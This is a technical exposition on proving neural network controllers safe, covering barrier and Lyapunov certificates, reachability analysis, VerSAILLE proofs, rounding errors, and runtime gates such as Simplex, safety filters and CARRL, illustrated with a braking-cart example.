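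A set is invariant if the plant can never leave it once inside. The recoverable set is invariant under full braking, because full braking reduces d and v²/6 at the same rate. Under any other command, the margin d − v²/6 shrinks at the rate v(1 + u/3). At 3.30 m and 4 m/s the margin is 0.633 m, and accelerating at 1.5 m/s² for 0.1 s reduces it by 0.611 m. To keep the plant in the set, the next command has to be −2.83 m/s² or lower, which is nearly full braking. The network would command 0 at that point, so the set is not invariant under the network alone.

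Invariance removes the need to predict the whole future. If one step from any state in the set ends in the set, a plant that starts in the set stays there from then on. The proof must cover every state in the set and, if disturbances such as wind act on the plant, every disturbance of the stated size.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function turns invariance into inequalities that a verifier can check. For the cart, let B = v²/6 − d, which is the distance the cart needs for stopping minus the distance it has. A function B proves safety if

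B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state x,  
B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state x, and  
B(x) ≤ 0 implies B(x⁺) ≤ 0, where x⁺ is the state one step later.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use similar conditions, with separate thresholds that keep a gap between the starting states and the unsafe ones. They also allow a weaker third condition, in which B has to stay low at the next step only if it has been low for the previous K steps. A simpler function may meet this condition.

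A safe system always has a barrier function of this kind, but knowing that one exists does not help to find it. For the cart, one follows from basic physics. For more complicated plants, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as B. Training tests the conditions only at sampled states, so a verifier must prove that they hold at all the others.

One can join the controller, the plant model and B into a single formula that takes the state x and returns B(x⁺). Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN can handle this formula just as it would a network, because it accepts any function made of supported elementary operations. The verifier then applies branch and bound to the region of states, discarding any boxes where B is positive throughout and bounding B(x⁺) on the rest.

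The cart network fails the check. At 3.0 m from the wall and 4 m/s, B is −0.33 m, so the cart can still stop. The network commands 0, and 0.1 s later the cart is 2.6 m from the wall but needs 2.67 m to stop, so B is positive.

### Lyapunov functions

A cart that brakes at once and never moves again satisfies every barrier condition. To show that a plant also reaches its goal, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. In discrete time, the main condition is

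V(x⁺) < V(x) for every state x in the region except the target.

Because V never rises, any set {V ≤ c} inside the verified region is invariant. If the plant starts anywhere in that set, it will approach the target.

Real plants face disturbances that never stop, so V cannot keep falling all the way to zero. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, therefore require V to fall only outside a small ball of radius μ around the target. They work in continuous time, where the condition is

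dV/dt ≤ −ω(x) whenever ‖x‖ ≥ μ, for every disturbance up to a stated size.

The positive function ω sets how fast V must fall. Under this condition, the plant ends up near the target and stays there, although it may never come to rest.

Wei and colleagues train the controller and V together, then verify that V is positive away from the target, that it falls as required, and that the ball lies inside {V ≤ c}. Their program uses branch and bound over the states, with limits on the slope and curvature of V to tighten the bounds. It accepts an inequality that holds to within a tolerance δ. A V that passes the check on its decrease therefore still falls if ω is larger than δ outside the ball.

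The guarantee applies only to starting states inside the invariant set, so a larger set makes it more useful. For a pendulum that a motor must hold upright, Wei and colleagues verified a set that covers between 72% and 75% of the states they considered, compared with 23% for a standard linear controller.

The computation grows quickly with the number of state variables, n. If the program uses only slope limits, the worst-case number of boxes is proportional to (1/δ)ⁿ, where δ is the tolerance. Curvature limits reduce this to (1/δ)^(n/2). For a plant with eight state variables, halving δ can multiply the number of boxes by 256 with slope limits alone and by 16 with curvature limits.

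### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis follows all possible motions forward in time. It starts with a set X₀ of initial states and computes X₁, the set of all states the plant can reach in one step, then X₂, and so on. If none of the sets up to X_T contains an unsafe state, the plant is safe for T steps. The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so programs enclose them in simpler shapes, such as boxes. The analysis remains sound because each enclosure contains every reachable state, though it may also contain unreachable ones.

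The method's main weakness is that it covers only the steps analysed, as the cart shows. Suppose the cart starts between 3.2 and 3.4 m from the wall, at 4 m/s. The verifier has proved that the network's command lies between 1.0 and 1.5 m/s² for these readings. After one step, the distance lies between 2.79 and 2.995 m and the speed between 4.10 and 4.15 m/s. These distances are all below 3 m, so the network commands 0 from then on. After seven steps the cart is still at least 0.30 m from the wall, so an analysis that stops there would find the cart safe, even though it crashes during the eighth or ninth step.

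A longer horizon would reveal this crash, but more error would accumulate, because each enclosure includes some states that the plant cannot reach and the next step starts from those states too. Programs can limit this error by analysing several steps together, but that requires a much larger calculation.

One can also work backwards from the unsafe states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that may reach a target, under at least one possible disturbance, from states that must reach it, under all of them. To prove that a plant avoids an accident, the program needs a set that contains every state that may lead to one. To prove that the plant reaches its goal, it needs a set that contains only states that must reach the goal, though not necessarily all of them.

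FABRIC runs the forward analysis for most of the horizon and the backward analysis for the last few steps, then compares the two sets where they meet. On a model of a car over 50 steps, this made each property four to eight times faster to prove. On an easy problem with a moving cart, it was slower than forward analysis alone.

### VerSAILLE: proofs for unlimited time

Cruise control has to be safe however long the journey lasts. Control engineers have proved some simple control rules safe for unlimited time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, showed in 2024 how to transfer such a proof to a neural network, using a method called VerSAILLE.

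It starts from a control envelope, a rule that defines which commands are acceptable in each state without choosing between them. For the cart, the envelope could allow full braking at any time and any other command that satisfies the distance condition, so a controller that follows it always has at least one option.

The proof that the envelope is safe uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for reasoning about programs that act on physical systems. In this language, the claim for the cart is roughly

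d ≥ v²/6 → [(control; motion)*] d ≥ 0.

The arrow means "if … then". The square brackets mean that d ≥ 0 holds after every possible run of the program inside them, and the star means that the program may repeat any number of times. In each round, "control" may pick any command that the envelope allows, and "motion" follows the equations d′ = −v and v′ = u for at most 0.1 s, or until the cart stops. To prove the claim, an engineer needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every round and implies safety. For the cart, d ≥ v²/6 meets all three requirements. Software called KeYmaera X checks each step of the proof.

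Another tool, ModelPlex, then converts the envelope into a formula that contains only the current state and the new command. Engineers originally used such formulas to check commands while a machine was running. VerSAILLE uses them before the machine goes into service, by asking a verifier to prove that the network satisfies the formula in every state allowed by the loop invariant. For the cart, the verifier would have to show that

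for all d and v with v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/6, the network's command u either is −3 or satisfies d ≥ 0.1v + 0.005u + (v + 0.1u)²/6.

If this holds, the network never outputs a command that the envelope forbids, so the proof for unlimited time also applies to the network. The verifier checks only inputs and outputs, as with an ordinary certificate, and does not need to model motion, but the limit on the output now depends on the state.

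The cart network fails this test at 3.0 m and 4 m/s. No network that takes only the distance as input can pass unless it always brakes fully, because at every distance there is a speed that requires full braking. A useful controller for this envelope must also take the speed as an input.

The condition contains a squared term, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote N3V, a program that encloses each curved boundary between straight ones and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. Because the straight boundaries are inexact, the verifier may report violations that do not exist. In the region around each reported violation, a ReLU network reduces to a single linear formula, so N3V inserts that formula into the original condition and solves it exactly, with no more unknowns than the network has inputs. This makes the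 method complete as well as sound for ReLU networks.

How the program divides up the problem also matters. In the aircraft example below, a straightforward division could produce up to 39 trillion separate questions, while N3V produced about 19,000.

Teuber and colleagues first tested N3V on adaptive cruise control, which is the cart problem with the wall replaced by a car moving ahead at constant speed. N3V took between 47 and 300 seconds to prove safety or find all the violations, depending on the network and the settings.

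The main test of N3V used eight networks, each with 270 ReLU units, that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The previous advisory determines which network is used. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below, with 6 to 40 seconds left before a possible near-collision. N3V proved that the two networks used after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, taking about 20 minutes for each. It found the other six unsafe and took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to map all the failures of each, which filled between about 5,000 and 49,000 regions of the input space. In one case, a network advises the pilot to climb and then reverses the advice, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later.

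The two positive results do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict", and when Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found failures in these two networks as well. The eight networks together are also unsafe, because the system can switch from a safe network to an unsafe one.

Another experiment shows why such proofs are worth the effort. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail, a danger the trials had not revealed.

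VerSAILLE starts from a proved envelope, which someone has to write for each type of plant, although recent tools can automate part of the work. The networks must also be small, because each proof has to cover the whole input space, not just the neighbourhood of one reading.

### Inheriting safety from another controller

Some plants already have a controller that engineers trust but that runs too slowly on cheap hardware. This is common with model predictive control. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) train a network to imitate such a controller and treat the difference between the two as a disturbance.

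If the network's command never differs from the original by more than ε, the next state differs by at most L_u·ε, where L_u limits how strongly a command affects the next state. A second constant, L_x, limits how much a difference in state can grow in one step. After n steps, the error in the predicted state is at most

L_u·ε·(L_xⁿ − 1)/(L_x − 1).

The designer tightens the limits on the state by this amount before training the network. The network then cannot drive the system out of the set of states in which the tightened problem has a solution. To guarantee ε, Alsmeier and colleagues combine Lipschitz constants with a requirement on how densely the training examples cover the states.

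The method needs no verifier after training, but its error bound can grow quickly with each step. With L_x = 1.1, ten steps multiply the one-step error by 16, and tightening the limits that much may leave the optimiser without a solution. Alsmeier and colleagues tested the approach in simulation on a chemical reactor with four state variables.

### Closed-loop results and run times

The table lists recent results for plants of different sizes. The times are for proving one property, except those from Alavi and colleagues, which cover training the barrier function.

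| Source | Plant | State variables | Horizon | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Unlimited | 13 s |
| Wei and colleagues | Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Unlimited | 8 min |
| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm | 8 | Unlimited | 9.5 h |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Car | 4 | 50 steps | 4–7 min |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Aircraft attitude | 6 | 10 steps | 58–70 min |
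| Teuber and colleagues | Aircraft collision avoidance | 3 | Unlimited | 17–21 min |
| Alavi and colleagues | Road traffic | 1,000 | Unlimited | 9 min |
| Alavi and colleagues | Power grid oscillators | 13,659 | Unlimited | 13 min |

Without special structure, today's methods can handle about six to eight state variables. The number of state variables largely determines whether a closed-loop proof is feasible, because branch and bound has to divide up the state space, whereas size was a poor guide to difficulty for a network on its own. The times in the first three rows are for the hardest of the three Lyapunov conditions, on a graphics processor. On the pole and the quadrotor, the older solver dReal ran for hours on the same condition without finishing, and α,β-CROWN failed with numerical errors.

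The last two rows rely on monotonicity. In a monotone system, raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step, so checking two corners of a box of states covers the whole box. With closeness to the wall and speed as its state variables, the cart is monotone while its command is fixed, because a cart that is closer or faster now will also be closer or faster a moment later. The network removes this property by commanding less acceleration as the wall gets nearer. Alavi and colleagues note that other systems can be embedded in larger monotone ones, but their results are for systems that are already monotone. Their proofs also use a simulator for the plant's response at selected points, so they are only as reliable as that simulator.

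### When the plant differs from the model

All of these proofs are about equations that a real cart may not follow. If the floor slopes down towards the wall by 1%, gravity reduces the braking by about 0.1 m/s². The cart then needs an extra 0.10 m to stop from 4.15 m/s, its speed after one step at 1.5 m/s². That is more than four times the 0.022 m margin. The proof holds only if the brakes are at most 0.8% weaker than assumed.

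The simplest remedy is to use the worst credible value in the model. If the designer can rely only on 2.9 m/s² of braking, the highest acceptable command at 3.30 m falls from 1.65 to 0.98 m/s², so the network's command of 1.5 m/s² is no longer acceptable. A verifier can also treat a variable value as an extra input and prove the property for its whole range, although each extra input makes the search larger.

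For errors that can't be traced to one wrong number, Wei and colleagues propose treating the difference between the true dynamics and the model as another disturbance. If someone can show that this difference never exceeds a function ε(x), the existing method also covers the real plant. The guarantee then holds with the same confidence as the bound, for example 99%. Finding the bound is a separate task that requires measurements on the plant.

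*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) compares the real loop with a reference loop that engineers already trust. The method replaces each uncertain part, such as an unknown delay or a neglected vibration, with an inequality that its input and output must satisfy. It then uses these inequalities to calculate the largest possible deviation between the two loops. If the reference cart always stops at least 0.5 m from the wall and the deviation in position cannot exceed 0.3 m, the real cart stops at least 0.2 m from the wall. Zenati and Aouf applied the method to a robot arm and a planetary lander.

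### Actuator lag and late commands

The distance condition assumes that the brakes act at full strength immediately. If they take 50 ms to respond, the cart covers 0.21 m in that time at 4.15 m/s, almost ten times its margin. The margin would cover a delay of only about 5 ms. If the motor keeps accelerating the cart at 1.5 m/s² during the 50 ms delay, the total stopping distance grows by 0.31 m, because the cart is also moving faster when braking begins.

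Here too, the remedy is to include the effect in the model. For a lag of τ seconds with the motor off, the condition becomes

d ≥ 0.1v + 0.005u + τ(v + 0.1u) + (v + 0.1u)²/6.

With τ = 0.05 s, the highest acceptable command at 3.30 m is only 0.23 m/s². Lag therefore affects this cart much more than the difference between bounds of 1.75 and 1.5 does, so a designer would gain more from faster brakes than from a better verifier.

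Timing errors in the computer have a similar effect. If the next command arrives after 0.12 s instead of 0.1 s, the cart uses another 0.125 m. The proofs behind VerSAILLE allow for irregular timing because they cover every interval up to a maximum T. The designer must choose T to match the slowest possible cycle, not the average one.

Methods that divide time into fixed steps have another gap, because they check the state only at the end of each step. This is enough for the cart, which is always closest to the wall at the end of a step, but an aircraft could pass through a forbidden region between two checks. The formula for each step may also be inexact. Akinwande and colleagues estimate the change in state by multiplying its current rate of change by the length of the step. For the cart, this would omit the term 0.005u, which is 7.5 mm at 1.5 m/s², or a third of the margin. Their model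 includes a disturbance at each step, which a designer can make large enough to cover this error.

### Finite-precision arithmetic

Verifiers usually assume exact real arithmetic, but a chip stores a limited number of digits. As an extreme example, suppose that a chip stores only three binary digits after the point and always rounds down. The constant −3.3 in the cart network becomes −3.375, and a reading of 3.4 m becomes 3.375 m. The first ReLU outputs 0.375, the second outputs 0, and the command is 1.875 m/s². This exceeds the 1.6 m/s² limit, even though a correct certificate for the original network guarantees at most 1.5 m/s² for any reading between 3.2 and 3.4 m. With a fourth digit, the command is 1.5625 m/s², which is within the limit but still above the proved maximum.

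Ordinary processors keep far more digits, but the order of operations can still change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore compute different outputs from identical weights. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity examine what this means for verifying deployed networks.

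*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends VerSAILLE to cover such errors. It describes the problem as a game in which the Demon chooses a command from the envelope and the Angel then alters it by up to a fixed amount δ. The envelope is robust if, in every state that can arise, the Demon has at least one command that remains safe whatever the Angel does. The requirement on the network is stricter, since every command it gives must remain safe under every such alteration.

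An envelope can be safe in exact arithmetic and still fail this test. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert give the example of a robot that sets its own speed towards a wall and cannot reverse. In exact arithmetic, it is safe if it never moves further in one cycle than the distance left. But when it is almost touching the wall, even a tiny error in the speed causes a collision. Stopping earlier does not help, because further speed errors can still carry the robot into the wall. If the robot is allowed to reverse, the envelope is robust as long as the error is no more than half the top speed.

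The original envelope for cruise control also failed, because it relied on braking at exactly the maximum rate. The cart's recoverable set has the same flaw, because at its edge the margin is zero and stays at zero only if the brakes deliver the full 3 m/s². Teuber, Lohar and Beckert changed the cruise control envelope so that it no longer needs exact braking and proved the new version both safe and robust.

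They then verified the networks again with errors allowed. For cruise control with a continuous range of commands, this took 9.3 minutes instead of 2. For the two safe collision-avoidance networks, it took 27 and 19 minutes, compared with 19 and 16 without errors. When a network chooses from a short list of actions, a tiny error can change its choice from "brake" to "accelerate", so the proof must show that such switches occur only in states where both actions are safe.

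Finally, a tool called Daisy generates code for the chip and calculates an upper limit on its rounding error. If this limit is no larger than δ, the proof, which covers unlimited time, also applies to the code. Cruise control needed numbers of up to 32 bits, while collision avoidance needed about 42. Generating the code took 1.5 to 2 hours per network, and developers need to do it only once per version.

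The allowance δ can cover actuator error as well as rounding error, but the two together must stay within it. The cart at 3.30 m stays safe if its command is off by up to 0.15 m/s². Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are many thousands of times smaller, so nearly all of the allowance is available for motor error.

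## The gate: when a command is passed, replaced or blocked

The cart network failed the closed-loop checks of the previous section, and many other networks are too large for anyone to attempt such a proof. With a gate, engineers can still use these networks. The safety case then has to show that the gate never passes an unsafe command and that the fallback works whenever the gate does not pass a command, instead of showing that the network always gives safe commands.

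### The gate as a decision rule

A gate takes the latest reading y and the proposed command u, and outputs the command that goes to the actuator. In the simplest design,

gate(y, u) = u if y and u pass a test, and the fallback's command otherwise.

Some gates instead replace an unacceptable command with the nearest acceptable one.

No command may reach the hardware except through the gate, a property that Kim and colleagues call non-bypassability. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) shows how to achieve this on a single chip. A hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, runs the network in one machine and the gate, the fallback and the motor drivers in another. The network has no connection to the motor. If the network's command is late or dangerous, the gate switches to the fallback.

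Engineers can do much of the gate's computation before the machine goes into service. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) compute a table, called a shield, that lists the permitted actions in every situation. They model the problem as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment picks the worst of its possible results. A program marks every situation that breaks a limit. It then marks every situation in which each available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this step until there are no more to mark. The shield forbids an action only if safety could no longer be guaranteed after it, so no shield could interfere less and still guarantee safety.

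The example is a car between two walls, on a road divided into cells. The shield stores earlier positions as well as the current one so that it can work out the car's speed and acceleration. To enforce a limit on acceleration, it must store the last two positions, which makes 10,000 combinations for 100 cells. The standard construction stores three positions and needs a million combinations. At run time the gate only has to look up the answer, which can be no more reliable than the simplified model of the road.

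A gate can also evaluate a formula, such as the cart's stopping condition, at every step using the current reading and command. Engineers prove the formula safe once, and the gate then evaluates it ten times a second. Either way, the gate's check relies on a proof completed during design.

### Three tests for the same command

Suppose that the cart's range sensor can be wrong by up to 0.10 m in either direction. A reading y is then consistent with any true distance from y − 0.10 to y + 0.10. A gate can deal with this uncertainty in three ways:

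- **Robustness:** pass the command if the network's output stays within stated limits for every reading within 0.10 m of y.
- **Recoverability:** pass the command if, for every true state consistent with y, the plant will still be in the recoverable set when the next command is due.
- **Best guaranteed outcome:** compare the available actions and choose the one whose worst result, over all consistent true states, is best.

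The robustness and recoverability tests give different answers for the cart at 4 m/s. The limit in the robustness test is again 1.6 m/s².

| Reading | Network's command | Shortest possible true distance | Distance required | Robustness | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.20 m | 1.0 m/s² | 3.10 m | 3.207 m | Pass | Block |
| 3.30 m | 1.5 m/s² | 3.20 m | 3.278 m | Pass | Block |
| 3.40 m | 1.5 m/s² | 3.30 m | 3.278 m | Pass | Pass |

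At a reading of 3.30 m, the true distance may be only 3.20 m, which is too short for a command of 1.5 m/s². If the gate passed the command in that case, the cart would hit the wall at about 0.7 m/s, even if it braked fully from the next step on. The robustness test would pass this network's commands at any reading, because the output cannot exceed 1.5 m/s².

The robustness test can also block a harmless command. Suppose the cart is moving at only 1 m/s, the sensor reads 3.15 m, and the test requires the output to stay within 0.2 m/s² of its current value. The output ranges from 0.25 to 1.25 m/s² over the neighbouring readings, so the command fails the test. But even an output of 1.25 m/s² would require only 0.32 m of the three metres available.

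### Judging one command without a certificate

The recoverability test does not use a robustness certificate. A certificate describes what the network would have commanded at other readings, but the motor will receive only the command the network actually gave, which the gate receives exactly. The only unknown is the true distance, and the stopping condition covers its worst value, so the test works equally well whatever produces the commands.

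*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) turns this into a general guarantee. At every step, either the machine executes an acceptable proposal, or the fallback takes over before any faulty check has occurred. The design-time part of the argument fails with probability at most η, and the same bound holds for every proposal generator in a stated class. Engineers could therefore retrain a network without repeating that part of the argument, as long as the new version stays in the class.

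The gate needs to check only one step because the commands it passes and the fallback both keep the plant in the recoverable set, which makes the set invariant. In the previous section, a cart that started 6 m from the wall at 4 m/s crashed although every command was within its limit. With the gate and exact readings, the cart is 4.28 m from the wall after 0.4 s and moving at 4.6 m/s. The gate must allow for a true distance as little as 4.18 m, but if the cart accelerated at 1.5 m/s² for another 0.1 s, it would need 4.23 m to stop. The gate therefore applies the brakes, and the cart stops 0.75 m from the wall.

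### What a certificate still adds

A certificate can show before release when the gate will pass every command from the network. The cart network never commands more than 1.5 m/s², so the designer can prove that, at 4 m/s, the gate will pass every command at readings of 3.378 m or more. Without this bound, the designer would have to test how often the gate interrupts the network.

Certificates also help a gate anticipate commands it cannot read yet. Suppose the gate passes a command of 1.5 m/s² at a reading of 3.40 m. The true distance is at most 3.50 m, and 0.1 s later it will be at most 3.09 m. At the new speed of 4.15 m/s, even a command of 0 would require 3.29 m. A certificate proves that the network never outputs a negative command, so the gate will not be able to pass the next command, whatever the sensor reads. It could therefore start braking gently now. Without the certificate, the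 gate could not rule out that the network would brake in time.

Finally, some outputs cannot be checked against the laws of motion. If a neural network processing camera images outputs "path clear", a stopping condition doesn't help, because the gate has no other way to detect an obstacle. A robustness certificate can rule out some errors caused by noise or tampering with the image, but not a wrong answer that stays the same when the image changes slightly.

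### CARRL: the best guaranteed outcome

Machine-learning researchers first used robustness bounds mainly to flag doubtful outputs. Everett and colleagues pointed out that a flag is of little use to a robot, which must act at every step. Their method, Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning (CARRL), uses the bounds to choose the action. They presented a first version in 2019 and completed an extended one in 2021.

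CARRL works with networks that estimate a value Q(x, a) for every action a in a state x. This value is the total future reward to expect after taking the action, with later rewards counting for less. A standard controller takes the action with the highest value at the reading y. CARRL uses linear relaxation to compute a lower bound Q_l(y, a) that holds for every state in the perturbation set around y, and takes the action with the highest lower bound:

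a_C = the action a that maximises Q_l(y, a).

Suppose a cart can continue or brake. Braking is always worth 6. Continuing is worth 10 if the cart can still stop later and −100 if it can't. At a distance reading of 3.30 m, a standard controller continues because continuing is worth 10 at that distance. CARRL also accounts for the possibility that the true distance is 3.20 m, where continuing is worth −100, so it brakes.

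The method also limits how much value this caution can cost. If x is the true state, a* the best action there and Q_u an upper bound, then

0 ≤ Q(x, a*) − Q(x, a_C) ≤ max over a of Q_u(y, a) − Q_l(y, a_C).

The best action's value is at most the highest upper bound, and the chosen action's value is at least its own lower bound, so the loss is at most the difference between these two bounds. In the example, this limit is 10 − 6 = 4. The controller can calculate it without identifying the true state or the best action.

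Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on a simulated cart that balances a pole and earns one point per step, up to 200. With exact readings, a standard controller scored 200. An attacker who could shift each of the four readings by up to 0.075 reduced its score to 105 by steering the network towards the action it rated worst. With ε set to 0.1, CARRL scored 200 under the same attack.

In a second simulation, a robot moving at 1 m/s chose among 11 changes of direction to avoid a pedestrian. Larger values of ε led to fewer collisions, but above about 0.2 the reward fell sharply, and at 2.0 the robot moved away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. One cause is that the bounds loosen as ε grows. Another is that a very cautious robot ends up in situations its training did not cover, where its value estimates are poor. In the video game Pong, the best ε was close to the actual size of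 the attack, which a designer won't usually know in advance.

The calculation is fast. On one ordinary processor, choosing an action with bounds took 0.68 ms for the pole and 1.85 ms for the pedestrian, compared with 0.24 and 0.30 ms without them. For ε below 0.1, more exact bounds led to the same action more than 99% of the time.

CARRL's guarantee covers only the values the network has learned, which may be wrong. If the cart's network had learned a value of 9 instead of −100 for continuing at 3.20 m, CARRL would keep the cart moving and its certificate would still be mathematically correct. Everett and colleagues assume that training finds the true values, but acknowledge that in practice it does not find them exactly. Widening all the bounds by a fixed allowance for this error would not change which action CARRL chooses, because it would lower every action's bound equally.

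CARRL therefore cannot replace a recoverability test where engineers can write one. Its advantage is that it needs no equations for the plant. The learned values can reflect things that are hard to put into a formula, such as how far a pedestrian tends to step aside.

### Simplex: switching between two controllers

The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple one that engineers trust. The gate lets the capable controller operate the plant as long as the plant stays in states from which the simple one can recover it. Chow and colleagues cite the Boeing 777 as a related case. It runs a complex flight controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

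Nesti and colleagues built two such systems with neural networks as the capable controllers. One is a Furuta pendulum, a pole that has to stay upright at the end of a rotating arm. The state x consists of two angles and their rates of change. Around the upright position, they calculated a region from which a simple linear controller can recover:

xᵀPx < 1,

where P is a matrix that makes the region as large as possible. When this number reaches 1, the gate switches to the linear controller. It returns control to the network only when the number has fallen below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. In a test, someone pushed the pendulum hard and the network began to lose control. The linear controller took over, steadied the pole and handed it back.

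This gate tests the present state but not the network's command. Nesti and colleagues note that a guarantee would require predicting the next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. It would occur on the cart, where a test of the present state would pass the network's command of 0 at 3.0 m and 4 m/s, the command that failed the barrier check.

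The other system is a rover that drives along a corridor. Three zones around the rover, based on lidar distances, set progressively stricter limits: 1.5 m/s, then 1 m/s, then a stop that a person has to release. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the gate ordered a stop within one 100 ms cycle. The researchers set the zones by experiment because wheel slip on the corridor floor is hard to model. They tested the front zones near the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s.

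The researchers kept the side zones small because the corridor is only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. The small zones are adequate because the network's last layer limits its speed commands to 1 m/s. This limit is in effect a simple certificate that holds for every input, and the gate depends on it here. In a simulated cyberattack, the researchers doubled the network's output, so the limit no longer held. The zones slowed the rover several times and it still reached the end of the corridor, but one successful run does not show that the side zones are safe at 2 m/s.

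Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose the same arrangement for machines that use very large general-purpose networks. They reason that engineers can verify a small safe controller and its switching rule even when they cannot formally analyze the large network.

### Filters that change the command as little as possible

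Switching to full braking is a drastic response to a command that is only slightly too high. A safety filter instead solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise (u − u_network)² over all commands u that satisfy the safety condition.

At a reading of 3.30 m, the cart's network commands 1.5 m/s², but the highest safe command at a true distance of 3.20 m is 0.95 m/s². A filter would send 0.95 m/s² to the motor. This gains little, because if the next reading is exact, only full braking will satisfy the condition. Filters are more useful when a small correction is enough, such as a slight change of direction that takes a robot past an obstacle.

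Many filters take their safety condition from a barrier function. Let h = d − v²/6 be the cart's margin, which must not become negative. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

so the margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small. For the cart, this gives

u ≤ 3(αh/v − 1).

The designer has to choose α. At 3.30 m and 4 m/s, the margin is 0.633 m. With α = 5 per second, the filter requires braking at 0.63 m/s² or more, although any acceleration up to 1.65 m/s² would be safe. With α = 10 per second, it permits an acceleration of 1.75 m/s², which is too much, because the condition assumes continuous correction and the cart holds each command for 0.1 s. This is one reason such filters have to run fast. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a filter that evaluates its barrier function several hundred times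 a second.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* that fixed, hand-tuned settings like α often make filters too cautious because they do not suit the controller being corrected. They train the controller and these settings together, and build the safety condition into the network's structure so that every output satisfies it without solving an optimisation problem at every step. The method still requires a valid barrier function to start from, and they have tested it only in simulation.

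Finding that function is harder for a robot in unfamiliar surroundings. Computing the best one for a known room can take a long time, and a mobile robot discovers the obstacles only as it moves. The navigation system just mentioned therefore uses a small network as the barrier function and a larger one to adjust it to each new observation. An error in the barrier function's slope passes directly into the command, so the filter is no longer a simple, proven check on a complicated component.

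### When the state estimate is poor

For the cart, the worst true state is always the one nearest the wall, so the gate can subtract 0.10 m from every reading. Other machines may have no single worst state. Suppose a robot's sensors detect a pillar ahead but can't locate it exactly. If the pillar is on the left, the robot should pass on the right, and vice versa. Neither direction is safe for every possible pillar position, so a gate that requires a command to be safe for all of them may stop the robot in open space.

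*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) describes this as the typical failure of filters that guard against a whole set of states. Filters that rely on a single estimate have the opposite problem and allow more collisions as the estimation error grows. The paper proposes a learned filter intended to avoid both problems and reports tests on a physical robot.

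*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the fixed error limit with a statistical one. It starts from a shield that assumes perfect perception. It uses recorded perception errors to compute a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and permits only actions that are safe in every state in that set. The method needs no model of how the camera produces its images. In simulated aircraft taxiing it improved safety, but the aircraft sometimes got stuck in states where the shield permitted no action.

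### Dangers that laws of motion do not describe

Kim and colleagues note that a filter based on physical limits cannot detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous. They propose two gates in series for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A decision gate examines the plan and can reject it or ask the user for clarification. An action gate then checks each motor command against physical limits.

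If every gate applies its strictest rule, the system as a whole can become too cautious. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing there holding the pan. They propose that the decision gate instead express the danger as a number, for instance by raising the required clearance from 0.3 m to 1.0 m. The action gate can enforce this clearance while the robot puts the pan down somewhere further away. The proposal is a design without experimental results, and the decision gate may itself rely on a large network that makes the same mistakes as the planner.

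### Certified control: evidence from the sensors

In 2020, Chow and colleagues took a different approach to the "path clear" problem. They required the monitor that acts as the gate to be verifiable, honest and sound. A verifiable monitor is small enough to prove correct or test exhaustively. An honest one intervenes only when there is a real danger, and a sound one prevents accidents in a wide range of typical conditions.

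They argue that a conventional monitor cannot be verifiable, sound and honest at once. One that never lets the car move is verifiable and sound but not honest. Automatic emergency braking is not sound, because it may act too late to prevent a collision. A monitor that uses the car's full perception system can be honest and sound, but is too complex to verify. A simpler monitor that brakes when enough lidar points are close will either brake for snow or miss a motorcycle, depending on the threshold.

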